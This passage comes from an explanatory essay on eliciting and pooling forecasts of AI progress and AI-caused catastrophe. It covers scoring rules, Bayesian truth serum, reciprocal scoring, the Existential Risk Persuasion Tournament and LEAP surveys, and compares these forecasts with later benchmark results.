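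Weighting answers by academic standing would make little difference in ESPAI, since highly cited researchers answered much like everyone else. The type of expertise matters much more. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median for extinction from AI was 0.38% among superforecasters, 2% among specialists in nuclear and biological risks, 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among 15 experts on existential risk in general. Using only the last group's median would give a figure more than twelve times as high as using only the superforecasters'.

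Past accuracy seems a fairer basis for weights, but it takes a long record to measure. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* says this takes around 100 different questions, and that the project that identified the first superforecasters took nine months to establish their skill. Luck has more effect on a short record. Someone who guesses at random on yes-or-no questions has a 38% chance of getting at least 6 out of 10 right, but only a 3% chance of getting at least 60 out of 100.

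Nobody will ever have such a record on human extinction. The world's continued survival provides some evidence, but very slowly. If the expert who says 80% by 2100 spreads that risk evenly over the years, she thinks humanity has about an 80% chance of surviving the next decade. The expert who says 0.1% is almost certain it will survive. Ten years of survival should therefore reduce her weight relative to his by only about a fifth. Any useful weights have to come from other questions, and skill on those may not carry over to extinction.

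### Can honest answers pay if the question never settles?

Weighting and pooling can't help much if experts don't report what they believe. *Collective Revelation* lists three useful features of a method for collecting expert opinions: it rewards honesty, allows for some experts being better informed than others, and works without a known outcome. Existing methods had only some of these features, and the paper presents its own method as the first with all three.

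Proper scoring rules, such as the one in the American football contest, reward honesty but need an outcome. Under another of them, the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who reports probability r scores ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is q, her expected score is

q · ln r + (1 − q) · ln(1 − r)

which is highest when r = q. If the event is human extinction, only the second term matters to her, for the same reason that a YES contract on extinction is worth nothing to her. That term is highest when r = 0, so the rule would reward everyone for calling extinction impossible.

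Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, needs no outcome. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts how many others will choose each possible answer. Her answer earns

ln(actual share of respondents who chose it / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean of everyone's predictions. She also earns points for predicting the shares accurately. Suppose the average prediction is that 25% of researchers will put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, and 40% of them do. Those researchers each score ln(40/25), or 0.47, and the others score ln(60/75), or −0.22.

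The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. A worried researcher usually expects to find more worried colleagues than an unworried one does. She should therefore expect the group to underestimate how common her view is, so reporting it honestly offers her the best expected reward.

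*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) found that the method made people more honest. However, the theory assumes that respondents start with the same beliefs and differ only in what they have learned since. That is doubtful for AI experts, some of whom disagree about whether human-level machines are possible. The method also rewards people for sincere answers, which can still be wrong.

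### Paying experts to predict one another

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a simpler method. The organizers recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two separate groups, and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Forecasters earn more the closer their predictions are. The idea is that each forecaster expects the other group to work hard and forecast well, so the best way to predict its median is to work out the right answer herself.

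Karger and colleagues tested this on questions with known outcomes by randomly assigning forecasters to three conditions. Those who predicted one another's forecasts were about as accurate as those scored with an ordinary proper scoring rule, and both groups did better than people with neither incentive. In another study, superforecasters used the method to estimate how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Nobody can observe how many people would have died under a different policy, so an ordinary scoring rule could not have scored these forecasts. The forecasters' estimates converged, and Karger and colleagues think their ranking of the policies looks sound in hindsight.

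The accuracy result is encouraging, but it comes from questions on which careful research could bring people closer to the truth. Karger and colleagues also describe how the method can fail. In their example, three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all answer zero without doing any work, all answer 100 million after a quick search, or all answer 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody can gain by being the only one to change their answer.

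The lazy solutions disappear if everyone knows that Anna always works hard and everyone believes that anyone who works hard will reach the same answer. That belief is hard to defend for extinction from AI, because the forecasts of the groups in the Persuasion Tournament were so far apart.

Forecasters may therefore report the consensus they expect instead of their own beliefs. Suppose the five experts from the beginning learn that they will earn money for predicting a similar group's median, and all expect it to be 5%. They should all answer 5%, including the one who believes 80%. Every pooling rule then gives 5%, and the experts seem to agree. The result isn't even a good measure of the consensus if they are wrong about what others think, and researchers may well be. In ESPAI's 2023 round, only 10% of those asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI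 would arrive, although the forecasts varied widely.

Private information creates a similar problem. A forecaster who knows something the other group doesn't should ignore it when predicting that group's median. Karger and colleagues reply that a large team will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This reply works for their example, an obscure article in a foreign language, but not for confidential test results at an AI company. Ines, the hypothetical researcher who now works at one, would have to leave out the information that outsiders most want from her.

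In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock nevertheless recommend using the method for existential risk alongside ordinary accuracy scores. They argue that even modest improvements in forecasts one to five years ahead could save a huge number of lives in expectation. To learn what experts believe, it would be safer to ask each expert for her own estimate and her prediction of the others' estimates, and to pay only for the prediction. She would then have no reason to replace her own estimate with the consensus, although she would still have no financial reason to think hard about it.

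### Counting the same opinion twice

Pooling different proxies makes sense only if they concern the same event over the same period. Even then, pooling can count the same opinion twice if one proxy is copied from another. Suppose a survey of AI researchers gives a 10% chance that AI will cause a disaster with at least 100 deaths by 2032, a $1 contract on the same event trades at 10 cents, and a panel of superforecasters says 2%. The mean of the three is 7.3%. But if the traders copied the survey, there are only two separate opinions, and their mean is 6%.

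The mistake is much worse if an analyst treats the survey and the market as independent evidence. Suppose she initially gives the disaster a 1% chance and raises that to 10% after seeing the survey, which multiplies her odds by 11. If she then multiplies them by 11 again because of the market price, she ends up at 55%.

The timing of price changes can help show whether traders copied a survey. If the price was 4 cents before the survey came out and jumped to 10 cents the next day, the new price probably comes mostly from the survey. If it was already at 10 cents, the traders may have reached that figure on their own, though they could have relied on an earlier round of the same survey. Researchers can also copy the market by looking up prices before they answer a survey. Some forecasts also overlap because they come from the same people. A superforecaster can sit on an expert panel, enter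 a forecast on Metaculus and trade on Polymarket, so her opinion counts three times.

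## Do the proxies agree, and do they predict what happens?

An analyst who knew which proxies work could rely on those instead of pooling. But a proxy can work in two ways. It is accurate if events happen about as often as it implies, and faithful if it matches what the people behind it believe. A price that one rich enthusiast has pushed up may match nobody's belief and still be accurate. A careful survey is faithful but inaccurate if everyone surveyed is mistaken.

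Researchers can't directly test the proxies' accuracy or fidelity on the question of extinction from AI. Instead, they judge accuracy using shorter-term questions whose answers are now known, and fidelity by checking whether different proxies agree and whether the same people answer consistently.

### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows both kinds of check. The FRI ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the FRI, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but these numbers are probably swapped, since 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions. The table shows the median forecasts, where extinction includes any fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

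| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Participants discussed the questions in teams, wrote out their reasons and could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will soon prove them wrong. They note in support that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. That pattern would also fit someone who sincerely expects a few ordinary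 years followed by a dangerous period.

The format may have been partly to blame. In the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Others blamed team loyalties and the slow exchange of written comments. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which left many of the arguments with only one side.

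About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a prominent cause, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, so some of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is in general.

Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive could explain part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the FRI asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Hadshar presents this as the effect of assuming AGI, but the later question, as she quotes it, didn't name a cause of extinction. In the main tournament, the medians for extinction from *any* cause were also 1% for superforecasters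 and 6% for experts in all fields. The rise may therefore come partly from the broader question.

The two groups were much closer on what to do. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, both gave AI the largest share, even though their stated probabilities differed eightfold. Anyone who inferred their beliefs from the allocations alone would have missed this disagreement.

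### Did the accurate forecasters worry less?

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
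| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the experts' combined probability would be 65 times the superforecasters'. But all four reflect language models improving faster than expected. If we treat them as a single surprise and compare the average probabilities, 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters, the ratio is only about 2.5.

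The experts' advantage disappeared over the full set of questions, where the two groups were almost equally accurate. Superforecasters came closer on the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, for example. They expected $4.50 per kilogram and experts expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends. Many of the questions favored this rule because they were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

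The FRI then checked whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about long-term risks, and found no evidence that they did. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of each risk were all close to zero.

This is weak evidence that no relationship exists, because scores on 38 questions depend a lot on luck. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and risk estimates would show up as 0.1 (0.2 × √0.25). With 169 people, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.08, so the FRI could easily have missed a relationship of that size.

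The fifth of AI experts who best predicted other forecasters' answers gave a median 0.24% chance of extinction from AI, compared with 3% for AI experts overall. But that group had only five members, and the near-zero correlations for actual accuracy give no reason to prefer their estimates.

### Newer forecasts that have met reality

LEAP's panellists also underestimated AI. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them for the best score any model would achieve on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on problems from the third quarter of 2025. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says the 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher.

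The result is surprising, but less so than it first appears. A reader pointed out under the post that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had together solved three, but none had solved more than one. A model that solves a fifth of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about 16% of the time. Later problem sets may also be harder.

In another example, LEAP asked how long a software task the best AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Task length is measured by METR as the time a skilled person needs. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. In under three weeks, the record had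 passed the public's median forecast for the end of the year and come close to the other two.

The median expert also expected AI to take until 2030 to reach eight hours. Even if the record took a year to double from its level in May, it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027.

Forecasts of AI's forecasting ability show the same pattern. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median year in which LEAP's panellists expected AI to beat superforecasters on a benchmark of forecasting questions as 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. AI had probably matched superforecasters on the benchmark by July 2026, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*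 reports that an AI also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, that September.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus still scored slightly higher than a team of the ten best bots, though the difference was far too small to rule out luck (p = 0.935). The bots have about matched the professionals without beating them, so the 2028 forecast could still prove right, but 2033 looks much too late.

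Not every group was too cautious. At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited its readers to make forecasts for 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

| Measure | Level when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
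| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters were unusually worried about AI. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. They predicted benchmark scores well, although some had an advantage because OpenAI's o3 model raised several of the starting scores while the survey was open.

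Within the survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest, so the results don't show that worried people understand AI better. The survey's respondents had a better record than the tournament's participants, but they had to forecast only one year ahead instead of two or three, so their record doesn't show that they were better forecasters.

### Why have some dates moved earlier and others later?

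ESPAI's 50% date for HLMI was 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus forecasts also moved closer over the longer run, from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, or around 2030. But on 26 July 2026, Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system was October 2032. The 2030 figure is approximate and covers more than one question, so the size of the recent delay is uncertain.

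The two trends cover different periods, so they don't contradict each other. ESPAI's latest respondents answered in December 2024, before the dates on Metaculus moved later. They may well have changed their minds in 2025 too. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind the AI Futures Model, also reports slightly earlier dates than before.

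Part of the delay on Metaculus could come from the passage of time. Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, with even odds of it happening within five years. Eighteen months later, AGI hasn't arrived and she has learned nothing else. She still gives even odds of AGI within five years, so her 50% date has moved from 2030 to mid-2031, though she is no more pessimistic about the technology. By contrast, the 50% date among ESPAI's respondents moved closer, from about 24 years away in 2023 to about 18 years away in 2024.

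Definitions can affect the direction of a trend as well as its starting point. Between 2016 and 2022, ESPAI's date for HLMI moved one year earlier, but its date for full automation of labor moved 28 years later, from 2136 to 2164, even though respondents to both questions had seen the same news. Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 identical tasks in 2022 and 2023. The average date for those tasks moved only one year earlier, compared with 13 years for HLMI. News about what AI can do next therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole 13-year shift, unless it also changed how respondents expected progress to continue after those tasks.

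The dates in ESPAI and on Metaculus, where people can join at any time, could also have moved because different people answered. LEAP largely avoids this problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, its participants rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

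These averages hide changes in individual forecasts. About 15% of the panellists raised their forecast by more than one point, while 11% lowered theirs by more than one point. So events in those nine months seem to have changed some panellists' minds, but not all in the same direction.

### The proxies side by side

The table lists the main results on economic growth, the arrival of advanced AI and catastrophe. "Not comparable" marks a number that measures something other than its column heading suggests.

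| Proxy | Growth | Timing | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, December 2024 | No figure | HLMI: 50% by 2042 | Extinction-level outcome at any time: median 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | No figure here | AGI: median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | Over 10% of people die by 2100: 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | No figure here | Not comparable: Nick Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 (superforecasters 1%, experts 9%) | Over 10% of people die by 2100: superforecasters 2.13%, AI experts 12% |
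| Metaculus | No figure here | First general AI system: October 2032 | Not comparable: 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage by 2032 (75%) |
| Polymarket and Kalshi | No figure here | Not comparable: OpenAI *announces* AGI before 2027 (about 12–15%) | No usable price for extinction |
| Real Treasury yields, end of 2022 | 2.6% a year for a decade, if past patterns hold | Not comparable: no single date follows from a yield | Not comparable: hope and fear can both raise the yield |
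| Yields around AI releases | Not comparable: a change in expected growth of −0.049 points, if nothing else changed | No figure | Not comparable: a change of −0.098 points in the yearly chance of extinction *or* abundance |
| Technology firms' investment | About 7% a year in the long run, under one model | No figure | Not comparable: the method cannot detect fear of extinction |

Even the remaining cells are not directly comparable. LEAP's date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' medians imply even odds of AGI by about 2057, 15 years later than ESPAI's date for HLMI. LEAP's AGI should arrive first, because it has to do only non-physical work, while HLMI has to do every kind of work. The order may be reversed partly because LEAP requires a commercial product that most panellists accept as AGI, whereas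 ESPAI requires only that HLMI be feasible. The surveys also have different respondents and pool their answers differently.

The tournament and LEAP asked the most comparable questions about catastrophe, because both asked about AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The tournament's AI experts gave this a 12% chance in 2022. Four years later, the median LEAP expert gave it 10% when told to assume rapid progress and 2% when told to assume slow progress. The difference is more likely due to who was surveyed than to experts becoming less worried, which would be odd given how surprisingly good AI models were in those years. LEAP's experts include economists and policy specialists, while the tournament drew heavily on people already involved with existential risk.

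Most of the other differences in the table don't show disagreement. The same person could consistently expect HLMI in the 2040s and growth of 2.6% for the next decade, while giving extinction a 10% chance and an OpenAI announcement of AGI this year a 12% chance. Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates across several independent methods strengthens the signal. It does to some extent, but survey respondents and Metaculus forecasters follow the same news, so the shift is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were fully independent.

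### From benchmarks to extinction

If superforecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, it is tempting to conclude that they must also underestimate the danger. Suppose extinction from AI is possible only if someone builds advanced AI by 2100. Then

P(extinction) = P(advanced AI by 2100) · P(extinction if advanced AI arrives)

Benchmarks are mainly evidence about the first factor, the chance of advanced AI. A forecaster who shares the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate might give advanced AI a 50% chance. Her second factor, the risk if advanced AI arrives, would then be 0.76%. If better benchmarks convinced her that advanced AI was certain, her overall estimate would rise only to 0.76%, about a quarter of the AI experts' 3%, so most of the disagreement would remain.

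The second factor could move either way. Hadshar's summary of the tournament's arguments includes the claims that AI systems may help with safety research, which would make faster progress less alarming, and that safety research is falling behind, which would make it more alarming. We can't tell from a mathematics score which claim is right.

Forecasters also err in both directions. The tournament's participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in green technology. The AI Digest's readers gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of AI's chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high in 2025, which it did. But they expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. People might therefore underestimate what AI can do and still misjudge, in either direction, how badly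 society will handle it.

Someone who accepts the medians of LEAP's experts would put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 10% in the rapid-progress scenario and 2% otherwise. If surprising benchmark results raised her probability of rapid progress from one in eight to one in four, her overall estimate should rise from 3% to 4% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%). She would have good reason to worry more, but we still wouldn't know whether the 10% and 2% estimates were right.

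### What better questions could establish

Surveyors could find out how people link the near future to the distant one by asking them before the near future arrives. Suppose Ines, the hypothetical researcher, gives an AI model a 20% chance of passing some difficult test next year. She says her probability of an extinction-level outcome would be 9% if a model passes and 4% if none does. Her current estimate should then be

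0.2 × 9% + 0.8 × 4% = 5%

If a model passes, the surveyor can ask her again. An answer near 9% would suggest that her original numbers expressed a real belief about how AI risk works. If she still says 5%, she may have learned something reassuring in the meantime, or her original answers may have been little more than guesses. If answers across a large panel consistently failed to move, that would be good evidence of guessing.

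If Ines had said 5% in both cases, she would have learned nothing about extinction from the result, however surprising it was. This may be why settled questions have done so little to resolve the dispute. The tournament found "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the people most and least worried about AI. When both sides predict the same thing, the outcome can't favour either of them. Surveyors would learn more from events that the two camps expect to turn out differently.

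Pairs of questions can also reveal inconsistencies straight away. The Forecasting Research Institute asks panellists for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI and the probability of a catastrophe from any cause. If a panellist gives the first a higher probability than the second, at least one of the two answers must be wrong, though consistent answers can be wrong too.

Conditional questions may be harder to forecast than ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes an FRI test in which AI forecasters that did well on ordinary questions did significantly worse on conditional ones. Humans may not have the same weakness, but a good record on ordinary questions doesn't establish that LEAP's slow and rapid estimates are reliable.

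The same approach could test whether prices reflect beliefs. Researchers could ask the people who trade an AI contract for their probabilities, then compare these with the price, as Wolfers and Zitzewitz did less directly with football forecasts. For interest rates, they could ask bond investors about both growth and extinction, since the yield alone can't separate the two. Basil Halperin has already worked on both bond markets and surveys, having co-written the original argument about interest rates and *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026).

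The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, including the one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. The FRI can then check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead differ from the rest in their views on extinction. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that their skill extends to 2100, but it would give analysts a better reason to trust one camp over the other.
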